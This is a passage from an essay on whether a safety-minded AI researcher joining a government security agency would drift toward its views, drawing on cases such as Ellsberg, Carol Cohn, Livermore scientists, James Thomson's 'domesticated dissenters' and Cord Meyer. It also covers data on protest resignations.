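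Ellsberg thought the corrected count of Soviet missiles also disproved the belief that the Soviets were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. If they had wanted to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, he reasoned, they would have built the missiles for it in those years, and they hadn't.

Suppose an analyst had been 80% sure in August that the Soviets were racing to build a force for a surprise attack. She would have had a 5% chance of finding so few missiles if they were racing, and a 50% chance if they weren't. Multiplying each starting probability by its chance gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for a race and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for no race. The news should therefore have lowered her confidence in a race to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.10), or about 29%. That is a large change, but it leaves room for other explanations of Soviet behavior.

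According to the September estimate, the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders had probably decided to build a few and wait for a better model. The agencies still thought those leaders wanted several hundred, and later events supported this view. By October 1963, the agencies expected 205 to 235 Soviet ICBM launchers to be ready by mid-1964. The September estimate had also confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Western Europe. Ellsberg may therefore have gone from overestimating the Soviet threat to underestimating it, since a government can decide against a crash program and still be dangerous. But the small number of ICBMs was strong evidence against the surprise attack he had feared, which had kept him working late into the night.

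The news changed his colleagues' work much less. Most of them, he writes, went on studying the vulnerability of American bomber bases and questioned whether the new estimate was reliable or mattered for the years ahead. They had some excuse, because the government classified the satellite program above Top Secret and only a handful of people at RAND knew about it. In Washington, Garthoff took part in an official review of what the new figures meant. As Ellsberg retells it, the group asked whether American forces were still adequate and decided that they were, but nobody asked whether there might be too many.

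Politics also kept the missile program going. Ellsberg says that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought about 400 missiles would be enough but expected to be impeached if he asked for fewer than 1,000. An economic adviser to President Kennedy valued missile orders as a way to stimulate the economy. If this account is right, correcting everyone's beliefs about the Soviet Union might not have stopped the buildup.

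### Learning to talk like a strategist

Carol Cohn (1987) describes in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* how her thinking changed without the kind of false figures Ellsberg started from. She was one of 48 college teachers who attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984, and she stayed for a year at the host university's center for defense technology and arms control. She opposed American nuclear policy and wanted to know how the strategists could discuss nuclear war so calmly. She found many of them charming and decent, and before long she was asking how she had come to think the way they did.

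She first learned the jargon, in which an attack on cities was a "countervalue" attack and dead civilians were "collateral damage". It was fun to use and made her feel in control, and the more conversations she had in it, the less frightened she was of nuclear war.

At first she tried to ask her questions in plain English. However well informed the questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded, so she gave in and used their jargon. The jargon let her join long discussions, but it had no word for peace. The closest term was "strategic stability", which referred to the balance between the two sides' weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. She found that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people the weapons would burn.

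Cohn thinks blunter words would not have solved this, because the theory itself was about weapons and left out people. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and it takes two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 500. Cohn quotes a writer who concluded from this kind of calculation that the attacker "ends up worse off". Yet a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated the victim's country and left the attacker's untouched.

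The calculation is useful because it shows which weapons make a surprise attack tempting. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five enemy missiles, and the side that fires first gains an advantage. But someone who does this calculation every day can forget what it leaves out.

The strategists' habits also affected how Cohn saw the Soviet Union. They planned around what the Soviets could do, reasoning that nobody could be sure what the Soviets intended. Cohn thought that people who ask only what an enemy can do soon assume that the enemy intends to do it. She sometimes compared two arms control proposals, decided which was better and prepared answers to the objections, and only later noticed that both assumed a permanent conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. She realized she had known this before she arrived and had since forgotten it.

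Ruth could lose sight of a question in the same way. Suppose every briefing on a new AI model includes how many months behind China is. She argues that the figure should be nine instead of six, wins, and goes home feeling that she has stood up to her colleagues. But no one at the meeting has discussed whether either country could control the model.

Cohn says that the language made some questions impossible to ask, though her own evidence suggests a milder effect. She writes that the strategists would have agreed that her moral questions were valid but would have called them separate questions outside their expertise. People who wanted restraint could also use the vocabulary. Arms controllers used the idea of strategic stability to argue for the limits on missiles and missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

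Her change was also temporary, at least while she was watching for it. She would argue over a new doctrine for a day or two, then step back, aghast at herself, and she later published a fierce critique. She was an outside observer who spent one year at a university, so we can't infer from her account what happens to employees. A recruit who stays for ten years and doesn't plan to write about her colleagues may step back less often.

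Some of the change in Cohn's thinking was learning. By the end she was asking which people and institutions were responsible for building more weapons, and she says she could not have reached such questions from outside. She had also come to doubt that fluency brought influence, because she suspected that officials used strategic language mainly to justify decisions they had made for other reasons. McNamara's thousand missiles would fit that suspicion. If she was right, a recruit who adopts the agency's language to influence its decisions may change their own thinking but have little effect on those decisions.

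### Designing bombs to keep the peace

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons before he moved to Livermore, California, in the late 1980s to study the people who designed them. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, some of them conservatives and others liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. They shared the belief that they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them, and Gusterson considered this belief central to life at the laboratory.

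Many of the nuclear weapons scientists Gusterson studied had joined their laboratory for interesting physics and good equipment. In his account, they grew surer of the laboratory's purpose by taking part in its work, above all in nuclear tests. A young scientist began by helping with other people's tests and might eventually run one. Senior colleagues looked for flaws in the design, and the scientist then waited to see whether it worked. A successful test raised the scientist's standing among colleagues and gave a feeling of mastery over something frightening. Gusterson compares the tests to initiation rituals and argues that they strengthened the scientists' faith in deterrence as well as in their bombs.

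A successful test is good evidence that a bomb works, but not that it will deter a foreign leader. The long absence of nuclear war is some evidence that deterrence works, though luck could also explain it. The scientists' confidence in the bombs seems to have made them confident in deterrence, which their work didn't test. Ruth could make the same mistake if she came to trust her agency's reasons for building an AI system because the system kept passing its security tests.

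The Livermore belief required scientists to assume that only weapons would restrain the Soviet Union, but not to hate it. That assumption was part of the job. A scientist who doubted it would also have had to doubt the point of years of work, so everyone there had a reason not to question it.

Gusterson met most of these scientists after they had joined, so selection and attrition may explain some of the agreement he found.

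He also studied antinuclear activists, his own side, and found that they had learned to be afraid through lectures, films and workshops, much as the scientists had learned to be calm. Ruth arrived at the agency with a fear of uncontrolled AI that she had learned among people who shared it, so her old friends can't assume that this fear came straight from the evidence and that only her later calm came from the people around her.

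### Reading threats every morning

Jack Goldsmith, a conservative law professor, took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the president and the agencies what the law allows, in October 2003. In *The Terror Presidency* (2007) he describes the threat matrix, a daily list of possible attacks on Americans. He says it is hard to exaggerate how much the constant flow of these reports affected the judgement of officials who had to prevent the attacks. James Baker, a Justice Department lawyer who dealt with intelligence, compared reading the matrix every day to being stuck in a room with loud Led Zeppelin music, and thought that people became paranoid after a while.

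Most of the threats were vague and came to nothing, but officials could seldom tell in advance which ones would come to nothing. They also knew that the public would blame them for an attack they failed to stop, but that few people would ever hear about an overreaction to a false report. So it was safer for them to treat every report as serious.

Several reports can also look like more evidence than they are. Suppose Ruth gives a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that a foreign service has a source inside a particular AI company. An informant then makes a claim that should double those odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Over the next month, the claim appears in five reports from different offices. If she doubles the odds each time, she reaches 32 to 19, or 63%. She would be right to do so if the reports came from five independent informants, but if they all quote the same one, four of her five revisions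 are mistakes. She may have no way of telling which is the case, because agencies often hide a source's identity even from their own analysts.

Goldsmith found the reports frightening and thought the officials who acted on them were sincerely trying to protect the country. But he withdrew legal opinions his office had written to justify harsh interrogation, because he thought their reasoning was badly flawed. He came to share his colleagues' fear without accepting everything they wanted to do about it. He left after about nine months, though, and he had not joined to restrain anyone, so his case doesn't show how long a recruit like Ruth could do the same.

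### When the adversary is dangerous

Someone who dismisses every warning about an adversary as a product of the agency's culture will also make mistakes. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and less than a month later a spy plane photographed them there. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons program in history. An analyst who dismissed reports of that program as Cold War thinking would have been badly wrong.

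Goldsmith's colleagues had a similar reason to take threats seriously, because terrorists had killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States two years before he arrived. Unlike the Soviet missile lead, that danger had already materialized. It would have been strange for officials to read threat reports with no more concern than before the attacks, even though the attacks didn't show that any particular report was true.

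Someone from a nonprofit that tests AI models may also have thought very little about espionage. If she becomes more worried about foreign spies in her first year at an agency, that is to be expected, because she is learning from people who know the subject. It would be more suspicious if her worry were still growing in her fifth year, because by then she should know enough that new reports reassure her about as often as she expects them to.

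Some recruits form their view of the adversary before they join an agency. Cord Meyer, who had campaigned for world government, was already an anticommunist when he joined the CIA in 1951. AI safety researchers also hold different views on China before any of them takes a government job.

Recruits can also learn from secret files that a rival is weaker than outsiders think. In the autumn of 1961, people cleared to see the new estimate of Soviet ICBMs had better reason to be calm about them than most newspaper readers did. Learning the government's secrets should have made a recruit who joined that September less afraid.

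### Did belief go further than the evidence?

Ellsberg's colleagues believed that the Soviet Union had a large missile force, that it was preparing to attack or blackmail the United States, and that the United States should respond by building many more missiles. Each belief needed separate evidence. There was some evidence for a large missile force, but the estimates went well beyond it. The belief about Soviet intentions rested largely on a picture of Soviet leaders that dated from the 1940s. The Air Force used that picture to help estimate the number of missiles, so its high estimate was not independent evidence that the picture was right. Even if the first two beliefs had been true, the third would not have followed, because the United States could have tried to negotiate a ban on missile tests instead.

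Ellsberg probably passes the entry test for most of this. If someone had shown him the secret estimates when he was a student who opposed nuclear weapons, he would very likely have drawn the same conclusions. By that standard he had learned something, though much of what he learned was false. The attitude that most clearly went beyond the evidence was his colleagues' contempt for the Army and Navy, whose lower figures came from the same evidence and turned out to be more accurate. His colleagues called those figures treasonous instead of answering the argument for them.

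Ruth's views about China can be separated in the same way. If she read solid evidence that a Chinese intelligence service had stolen an AI model, she would learn something about theft, as she did from the encryption news. She would need other evidence to conclude that China would run a dangerous system without safeguards, or that the United States would be safer if it moved faster.

It also matters whether good news can change Ruth's mind. The Army and Navy could say that finding launch sites would have raised their estimate. The Air Force had an explanation ready whenever analysts failed to find a site, but even it cut its figure from at least 120 to about 50 when the photographs came in. The main estimate fell by about three-quarters in three months. People whose plans depended on the old figure were slower to change, and Ruth could be too. If reports that China is a year ahead persuade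 her to support a faster American program, and the agency later finds that China is two years behind, she should be willing to reconsider her support as well as correct the number.

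## How can dissenters be absorbed without changing their minds?

Ellsberg's colleagues worked on the missile buildup because they believed in it. Other officials have helped carry out policies they always thought were mistaken. Ruth could likewise stop restraining her agency while still ranking loss of control first.

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson (1968) asked what had happened to the experts and doubters in the American government while it escalated the Vietnam War. He had been one of them. He worked at the State Department from 1961 to 1964 and then for two years on the White House's National Security Council staff, according to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave his essay an award.

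Some doubters lost their place in the discussion. Thomson wrote that the more sensitive an issue became, the more completely senior generalists took it over from the specialists. Paul Kattenburg, who had known Vietnam longer than anyone else at the State Department and kept voicing his doubts, ended up in a consular post in Guyana. Other doubters stayed in the discussion and kept objecting, but the war still grew.

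### How a doubter becomes harmless

Thomson called what happened to these people the domestication of dissenters. He thought it met a need on both sides, because the dissenter wanted to stay in the group and everyone else wanted a clear conscience.

The group began by giving the doubter a recognized role. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, started to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to act as their in-house devil's advocate. President Johnson is said to have greeted his aide Bill Moyers at meetings with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's boss called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

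As the war escalated, the group periodically asked Ball to give his view and listened to it. Thomson assumed that they all felt good, Ball because he had fought for what was right and the others because they had given the case against escalation a full hearing.

A person with a fixed role also becomes predictable. The economist Albert Hirschman, drawing on Thomson's essay, pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that a predictable dissenter loses power because colleagues who know what he will say can discount it in advance. Suppose half the AI systems that Ruth's agency wants to deploy are unsafe. If she objects to 60% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones, a system she objects to has an 86% chance of being unsafe. If she objects to 95% of the unsafe systems and 90% of the safe ones, that chance is only 51%.

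In the second case, Ruth's colleagues are right to give little weight to the mere fact that she has objected. They should still consider her reasons, which might be different and good each time. But busy people who have heard ten objections from "the safety person" may not listen closely to the eleventh.

An institution can also use its doubters to calm its critics. The White House did this as protest against the war grew, because its doubters were the most believable. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, whom he describes as a brilliant and humane doubter, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, drafting the president's replies to important critics and meeting delegations of angry Quakers and professors. Thomson dealt with a women's peace group. Both had orders to keep such people away from the policymakers. When Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*,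 he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

Ruth's agency might likewise send her to reassure AI safety researchers, who would trust her because she used to be one of them. She could then do more harm than if she had never joined, even if she agreed with everything the researchers told her.

Dissenters can also end up promoting part of an escalation they oppose. In late 1964 and early 1965, some State Department planners who wanted peace and strongly opposed bombing North Vietnam proposed sending American ground troops to the South instead, to give the United States something to bargain with. Other civilians who wanted peace hoped that bombing would force early negotiations, and many officers favored bombing because they dreaded another land war in Asia. By late 1965 there were air strikes and ground troops, but no negotiations.

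Thomson's account is one man's recollection, and he could only guess at Ball's feelings. He also conceded that things might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. His evidence shows that the doubters failed to stop the escalation, but it doesn't show that they made no difference.

### The effectiveness trap

In the Washington Thomson described, an official's most important asset was his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made people listen to him. The most ominous rumor about an official was that he was beginning to lose it. Officials therefore kept quiet about one issue to keep their influence over the next. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap, and thought it also kept them from resigning in protest. Fear for their careers can't fully explain their silence, because he also saw it in wealthy and famous men whose place in history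 was secure.

Staying silent can look sensible each time a dissenter considers objecting. Suppose Ruth thinks a blunt objection would have a 20% chance of changing a decision but would also get her dropped from future meetings. In March, the agency is about to shorten a safety test. She rates the harm at 10 points, so objecting is worth an average of 2 points to her (0.2 × 10). She expects a 20-point decision in the autumn, when objecting would be worth 4, so she stays silent. By autumn, she expects a 40-point decision later, so waiting again looks twice as good as speaking. If the next issue always looks twice as important, she will keep waiting and never use the influence she saved.

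She wrongly assumes that she will speak next time. In the autumn, waiting is better than speaking only if she is more than 50% likely both to be in the room for the later decision and to object to it. Her record is the best guide to that probability. If she stayed silent at the last ten meetings so that she could object at a later one, she should doubt that she will speak at the next.

Ruth's influence may also fade if she doesn't use it. People who have never seen her insist on anything have no reason to think she would, and they may stop asking what she thinks.

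Ball had warned President Kennedy that sending troops would put 300,000 men in the paddies and jungles within five years. But even he held back in the crucial months of 1964 and 1965. According to The American Conservative's *Quitting Time?* (2026), he delayed sending Johnson a blunt memo in which he called the war unwinnable.

Wishful thinking makes waiting easier. Thomson recalled that he and others got through 1965 and 1966 by telling themselves that peace talks would surely begin within six months. The prospect of promotion can have the same effect. Alexandra Hall Hall worked in the State and Defense Departments on loan from the British government. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021), she found that American career officials could suggest improvements to a policy but weren't expected to challenge it seriously until they reached the senior ranks. A recruit who accepts this may put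 off objecting for fifteen years, telling herself that she will soon be senior enough.

The trap can also continue after someone leaves. Jill Rutter, a British official who resigned as the finance minister's press secretary in 1997, later turned down an invitation to testify before a parliamentary committee, partly because she thought she might want to return to government. Thomson left the White House quietly in the fall of 1966. By his own account in the Los Angeles Times' *Memoirs From a Veteran of the Foreign Policy Wars* (1993), he took nine months to start writing against the war.

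### Why people stay when the stakes are highest

Hirschman's 1970 book says that when a firm, an organization or a state gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. His third term, loyalty, was roughly an attachment that makes people slower to leave. It can also make them complain more, because they want to repair the place. The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) instead describes loyalty as staying silent.

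Objections carry more weight when the dissenter might resign. Hirschman argued that a domesticated dissenter has given up this threat in advance, since the group tolerates him on the understanding that he will stay on the team. If everyone at the agency knows that Ruth will never resign, they can overrule her without risking her departure.

At first Hirschman treated voice as a burden people accept to get results. The protests after American troops invaded Cambodia in 1970 reminded him that speaking up can be deeply satisfying in itself. That satisfaction may help explain why Ball's colleagues could keep him on board by listening to him. An official who gets much of what he wants from being heard may mind less when the decision goes against him.

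Hirschman also explained why opponents of a terrible policy might stay longest. A shopper can escape a bad toaster by switching brands, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, so leaving doesn't free her from the harm. If she believes her presence makes the policy even slightly less bad, she will feel more obliged to stay as it gets worse.

This reasoning should tempt safety-motivated recruits more than most officials, because the recruits think everyone alive is at risk. Suppose Ruth believes that staying lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, she saves one life on average by staying. If it would kill a billion, she saves 100,000, and resigning starts to look unforgivable to her.

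But the same multiplication applies to leaving. If resigning and campaigning for stricter rules, without revealing any secrets, could lower the chance of disaster by 2 in 10,000, she would save twice as many lives outside as inside, whether the disaster threatened thousands or billions. The size of the danger is a good reason to accept a personal sacrifice, but she can't use it to decide whether she would do more good inside or outside.

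### How often do officials resign in protest?

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied twentieth-century resignations by senior officials for their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticized the government loudly, clearly and by name within the six months before leaving or the two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports their main figures for the United States and Britain.

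| Country | Resigners who protested publicly | Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | Quiet resigners who later regained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.7% | 3% | 20% |
| Britain | 53.8% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

American officials who resigned in protest were also less likely to return to government in any role: 11.8% did, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck thought much of the difference between the countries arose because British ministers usually keep a seat in Parliament after they resign, while Americans who leave the cabinet have no seat to fall back on. Thomson had made the same point in 1968.

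The 8.7% is a share of everyone who resigned, including people who were tired or had found a better job. Suppose that 30 of every 100 resigners left because they opposed a policy, and 9 of those 30 said so. The share of dissenting resigners who spoke out would then be 30%. Neither percentage includes dissenters who never resigned.

Motives are also hard to establish. In November 1967 Charles Frankel, an assistant secretary of state, wrote in his resignation letter only that he wanted to return to private life. According to Papers Past's *Official Resigns in Dismay*, his associates said he was dismayed over Vietnam but disappointed mainly by Congress's refusal to pay for educational and cultural attachés abroad. Shapiro raises a similar doubt about later careers. A protester may not have returned to government because he had made enemies, or because he no longer wanted a government job.

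The count is also half a century old, and public protest has become more common since. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, found that more than a hundred federal officials resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, counted 72 public protest resignations in the early months of his second. Common Dreams reported that CREW called that level "without known precedent". Heads of intelligence bodies sometimes resign in protest too. Joe Kent did so in 2026 as director of the National Counterterrorism Center, where Nolan had studied analysts.

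Many more people may disagree without leaving. When Josh Paul resigned from the State Department in 2023 over American support for Israel's war in Gaza, people who felt the same way sent him many private messages. The Nation's *Memo to Biden Administration Policy Dissidents* also quotes a civil servant who feared losing a security clearance for criticizing the president. Someone in Ruth's position would lose access to her work if she lost her clearance, so she has an extra reason to keep quiet.

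### The case for staying

Shortly before his death, Ball explained that he hadn't hinted at resigning because Johnson would have had the White House leak that Ball was incompetent and on his way out anyway. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had lost faith in the war by 1967 but kept silent after leaving office. The Spokesman-Review reports that he later said speaking out would have made no difference.

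Eric Rubin, a career American diplomat whom Hall Hall interviewed, likewise thinks officials overestimate what a resignation can do. It might bring a few days of news coverage and an invitation to speak at a think tank. He says the diplomats who resigned over the invasion of Iraq had no effect on the rush to war.

Staying can also protect something that resigning would destroy. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned. Robert Bork, next in line, also opposed the firing, but he carried it out. He told Congress he doubted that any of the department's senior officers would have stayed if he had resigned too. Both men who resigned had told him to remain. He kept Cox's team at work and appointed a new prosecutor, which Shapiro considers important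 to the successful prosecution of the case.

Shapiro also credits the two resignations with helping force Nixon to hand over his White House tapes and accept a new prosecutor. So the good outcome depended on both the resignations and someone else staying, and it's hard to say how much each contributed.

Threats to resign can work where actual resignations do not, because the government can still keep the official by backing down. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration planned lie-detector tests for everyone with access to highly classified information. Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters he would leave the day the government told him it didn't trust him, and the White House quickly backed down, according to Brown University. Shultz also objected forcefully in private meetings to selling arms to Iran, but the sales went ahead. The lie-detector plan was easier to give up. As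 a cabinet secretary, Shultz could make the threat alone, but a technical specialist like Ruth would need others to join her. Clark finds that the threat to resign is most powerful when a group of senior officials makes it together.

Formal channels let employees object without threatening the institution. After Vietnam, the State Department set up its Dissent Channel, which lets employees send objections to senior leaders and expect a written reply and protection from retaliation. Rubin and twelve colleagues used it in 1993 to oppose American policy on Bosnia. The secretary of state met them and said he had already considered their arguments. Rubin felt he had received a fair hearing, and he suffered no consequences, though he acknowledges that dissenters' careers can quietly stall.

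Harry Kopp, another former official, has written that about ten messages a year have gone through the channel and that only a handful have affected policy. He still thinks it has value because it keeps disputes out of public view and reduces resignations. Thomson might have called this domestication, since a dissenter can get a hearing and a courteous reply, then return to work with the policy unchanged.

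Still, quiet influence is rarely recorded. If Ruth persuades a manager over lunch to drop a reckless proposal, no memo will mention the proposal or her part in stopping it, and her friends will see only the decisions she failed to change. Clark borrows the legal philosopher David Luban's term "desk mitigator" for an official who uses their position to soften bad policies. Clark notes that such a person needs a workplace with room to maneuver. Thomson criticized the trap, but he wrote in 1993 that staying in the hope of mitigating a bad policy was an honorable choice.

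### Telling patience from the trap

A patient official and a trapped one can give the same explanation for keeping quiet, so what they decided beforehand is more informative. In 1980 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and President Carter overruled him. The Foreign Service Journal (2003) recounts that Vance decided to resign whether the mission succeeded or failed, and said nothing in public until it was over. A success would have given him an easy reason to stay, but he had made up his mind before he knew the result, so he was not using his silence to put off the decision. His case is evidence that he kept his independence, but not that he had influence, since he didn't stop the mission.

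A red line has to be specific to serve as evidence. After the 2016 election Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, advised conservatives who joined the Trump administration to keep a signed but undated resignation letter in their desks. Five days later he withdrew the advice and told them not to join. An undated letter shows that someone has thought about leaving but not what would make them leave, so they could keep it in a drawer for years without breaking a promise to themselves.

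Suppose Ruth writes down that she will resign if the agency deploys a system that has failed a test for deception. If the agency does this and she leaves, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the wartime atomic bomb project, she was not trapped. If she stays and decides her condition should have been two failed tests, she was probably trapped. She could have a good reason to change her condition, such as learning that the test often fails harmless systems, but that reason is much more convincing if she gave it before the system failed.

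Her record on smaller issues matters too. Someone who is saving her influence for important decisions should sometimes use it, so her friends could ask when she last lost anything by objecting. She could also write down before each meeting what she expects the agency to decide if she says nothing, then compare that forecast with what it decides after she has spoken. If the agency does what she predicted forty times out of forty, she has little reason to think she is changing much. If it departs from her forecasts in the direction she argued for, she has some evidence of influence, though a colleague may have made the same case.

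Outsiders may have to wait for documents or for testimony from people who disagreed with her. That testimony would be especially useful, since they have no reason to flatter her.

### Why the remedy depends on the diagnosis

If Ruth were trapped, no test for value drift, such as a survey of her opinions, would detect it, because she would rank the dangers the same way in year five as on her first day. Leaving the agency would reveal it, because her conduct would change while her beliefs stayed the same, as happened with Thomson once he began to write.

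Friends who think she has come to think like the agency might argue with her, send her new research or invite her back to their conferences. None of this helps if she still agrees with them. Savings, a job offer elsewhere or colleagues willing to object with her would help more, because each would make it less risky for her to object. If her views have changed, these would only make it easier for her to say what the agency already thinks.

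Dissenters who are absorbed without changing their minds can still change them later. Thomson observed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in its being right, and that the stake grows with each related decision. Ruth could come to justify her silences by accepting the agency's values, as Schein's newcomers did to justify their small commitments.

Thomson ended his essay with a story about Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war. Asked how to bring peace to the world, Stimson is said to have recommended bringing to Washington a few able men who believed peace was possible, working them until they no longer believed it, and then replacing them with others who did. Replacing people this way might restore conviction to an office whose staff had lost it. But Ball still had his convictions when he left in 1966, and a successor who shared them would have been just as easy to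 ignore if he had also become the in-house devil's advocate.

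## What became of reformers who took security jobs?

George Ball and James Thomson were officials before they were dissenters. Cord Meyer, Harold Koh and Timothy Edgar, like Ruth, were dissenters first. Each spent years as a campaigner or critic and then took a government job close to what he had criticized. For each man, it matters what he wanted at the start, what changed and when, because the job can't have caused a change that came before it.

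### Cord Meyer before the CIA

Meyer lost an eye in July 1944 when a Japanese grenade exploded in his foxhole on Guam. His twin brother died on Okinawa the following year. In 1945 Meyer went to San Francisco as an aide to an American delegate at the conference that drafted the United Nations (UN) Charter, and he left convinced that the new organization was too weak to prevent a third world war. The bombing of Hiroshima that summer persuaded him that much of humanity would not survive such a war.

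Merle Miller, a novelist who had worked with Meyer in a veterans' group, described these years in a New York Times Magazine portrait, *One man's long journey* (Miller, 1973). He recalls that in the spring of 1946 Meyer told an audience that world government was possible in their lifetime and received a standing ovation. Miller wrote in his journal that night that Meyer might become "the first president of the parliament of man".

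Meyer soon became president of the United World Federalists. According to *In a Drawing Room*, a Time profile from when he was 27, he wanted all nations to surrender their arms to the UN, keeping only what they needed for order at home. A UN police force would defend them against aggression, and an assembly would pass laws, with the Security Council as its cabinet. He left out a full world constitution because he thought there wasn't enough time for one.

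By then Meyer had already fought communists in the American Veterans Committee, a liberal rival to the older veterans' organizations. In the autumn of 1946 the group began gaining hundreds of members a month, which delighted its leaders until they discovered that communists were trying to take it over. Meyer chaired one furious meeting on the group's platform that lasted until after seven in the morning. He won, but Miller says he kept brooding over the names the communists had called him, among them "the fig leaf of American imperialism". Communists also attacked him for leading the federalists, according to *Uncloaking the Dagger*, Reason's review of his memoir.

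So Meyer saw communists as opponents four or five years before he worked for the CIA. Much of his adversary focus was therefore selection.

But he still supported world government after the fight, and in October 1947 he published *Peace or Anarchy*, his book arguing for it. For a time he distrusted communists but still wanted the Soviet Union to hand over its weapons along with everyone else. He gave up on that plan some time before he joined the CIA in 1951.

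Meyer had reasons to give up on federation that had nothing to do with the CIA. The plan needed Soviet consent, but the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and its ally North Korea invaded the South in 1950. Suppose Meyer put the chance of Soviet consent at 20% in 1947 and at 1% by 1951. He could have wanted peace as much as ever and had only a twentieth as much reason to campaign for federation. If he reasoned this way, he changed course because he had learned from events.

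### Cord Meyer inside the CIA

Meyer gave up a doctorate at Harvard during the Korean War and looked for work in foreign policy. Allen Dulles offered him a job at the CIA, and Meyer asked the columnist Walter Lippmann for advice before accepting. The move stunned some of his fellow activists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cord Meyer Jr.; CIA Spymaster Ran Covert Operations in Cold War*. But Miller remembers that in the early 1950s people thought it respectable and even admirable for a liberal to join the agency, because someone had to keep it out of the hands of reactionaries. Meyer's friends approved for that reason, though it may not have been his own reason for joining.

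Soon afterward, during the hunt for communists in government, officials accused Meyer of disloyalty based on innuendo and hearsay about people he had known. He nearly lost his job. Dulles stood by employees whom he had investigated and believed innocent, and Meyer later wrote that this did a lot for the agency's morale. It must also have given Meyer a reason for loyalty to the CIA that was unrelated to Soviet behavior.

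Until the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the payments in 1967, Meyer ran secret CIA funding of organizations that the public thought were independent, including the National Student Association and the literary journal *Encounter*. According to the agency's own history, *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), the CIA supplied most of the student association's operating budget. A few of the association's leaders knew this, but most of its members did not. Every president from Truman to Johnson approved programs of this kind.

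In one way the payments fit Meyer's earlier politics. The CIA was backing the noncommunist left, his side in the veterans' committee, against the same opponents. Miller was upset by the deception but noted that the harshest early criticism came from right-wing members of Congress, who disliked the groups that got the money.

The methods are harder to reconcile with his past. In 1946 he had fought people who were trying to take control of a voluntary organization by stealth, but in the CIA he helped steer such organizations without their members' knowledge. Warner found that the subsidies changed the student association and brought its interests closer to the agency's. Ruth's friends fear that something similar has happened to her.

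Meyer said in 1978 that the aim had been to let the American point of view be heard at a time when Soviet agents were successfully recruiting student organizers. The Soviet recruiting was evidence that the United States needed to compete for students' support, but it doesn't explain why he came to accept deceiving the students whose organization he was funding.

### The publisher's proofs

In the summer of 1972 Meyer visited Harper & Row, which was about to publish *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia*. The book, by the Yale graduate student Alfred McCoy, linked the CIA to the drug trade. Meyer asked Cass Canfield, an old ally from the world government movement, to let the agency read the proofs. He said the book might harm the country and was probably inaccurate and possibly libelous. The publisher sent the proofs, and the agency suggested changes, which McCoy's editor called "laughably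 pathetic". Harper & Row published the book unaltered.

The only thing Miller found astounding about the episode was that Meyer had made the request. He thought that if he had described the scene to Meyer more than twenty years earlier, Meyer would have dismissed it as preposterous. Miller, who knew Meyer before he joined, was in effect applying the entry test. A former friend told Miller that the man who wrote Meyer's famous war story "must have died a little the day he walked into Harper & Row".

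Neither Miller nor the friend was a neutral witness. Miller was a writer defending writers, and he had once admired Meyer so much that any later career might have disappointed him. The friend had not seen Meyer for fifteen years. Meyer denied ever intending to suppress the book, and a young man who cared about the truth could have accepted that a publisher should check a serious accusation. But the agency wanted to do the checking itself, before the public could read the accusations against it. It is hard to think of anything Meyer could have learned about the Soviet Union that would justify this.

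Meyer's 1980 memoir, *Facing Reality*, gives a very different picture of his career. The publisher's description of a 1982 edition presents his life as a single search for a peaceful world that led him from the battlefield to the federalists and then to the CIA. Kirkus Reviews (1980) noted that some people had always seen his move to the CIA as a betrayal, but that in his own account "no change of heart or mind is evident".

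The title of Meyer's memoir implies that he learned something, and about the Soviet Union he may have. But a memoir is weak evidence on this point, because even someone whose thinking had drifted a long way would probably remember it as consistent. The book's arguments are more revealing. According to Reason, Meyer at 60 wanted the United States to regain its capacity for covert action, and considered it naive to think that intervening in other countries does more harm than good in the long run. At 27, he had told people who called him naive about federation that "if this hope is naive, then it is naive to hope".

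He still held these views after retiring in 1977, so the exit test doesn't help, and the agency had given him three medals for the work he was defending. The best reading is that his view of the adversary came mostly from his experience before joining, and that he later drifted on what he was willing to do about it and how much he thought the public should know.

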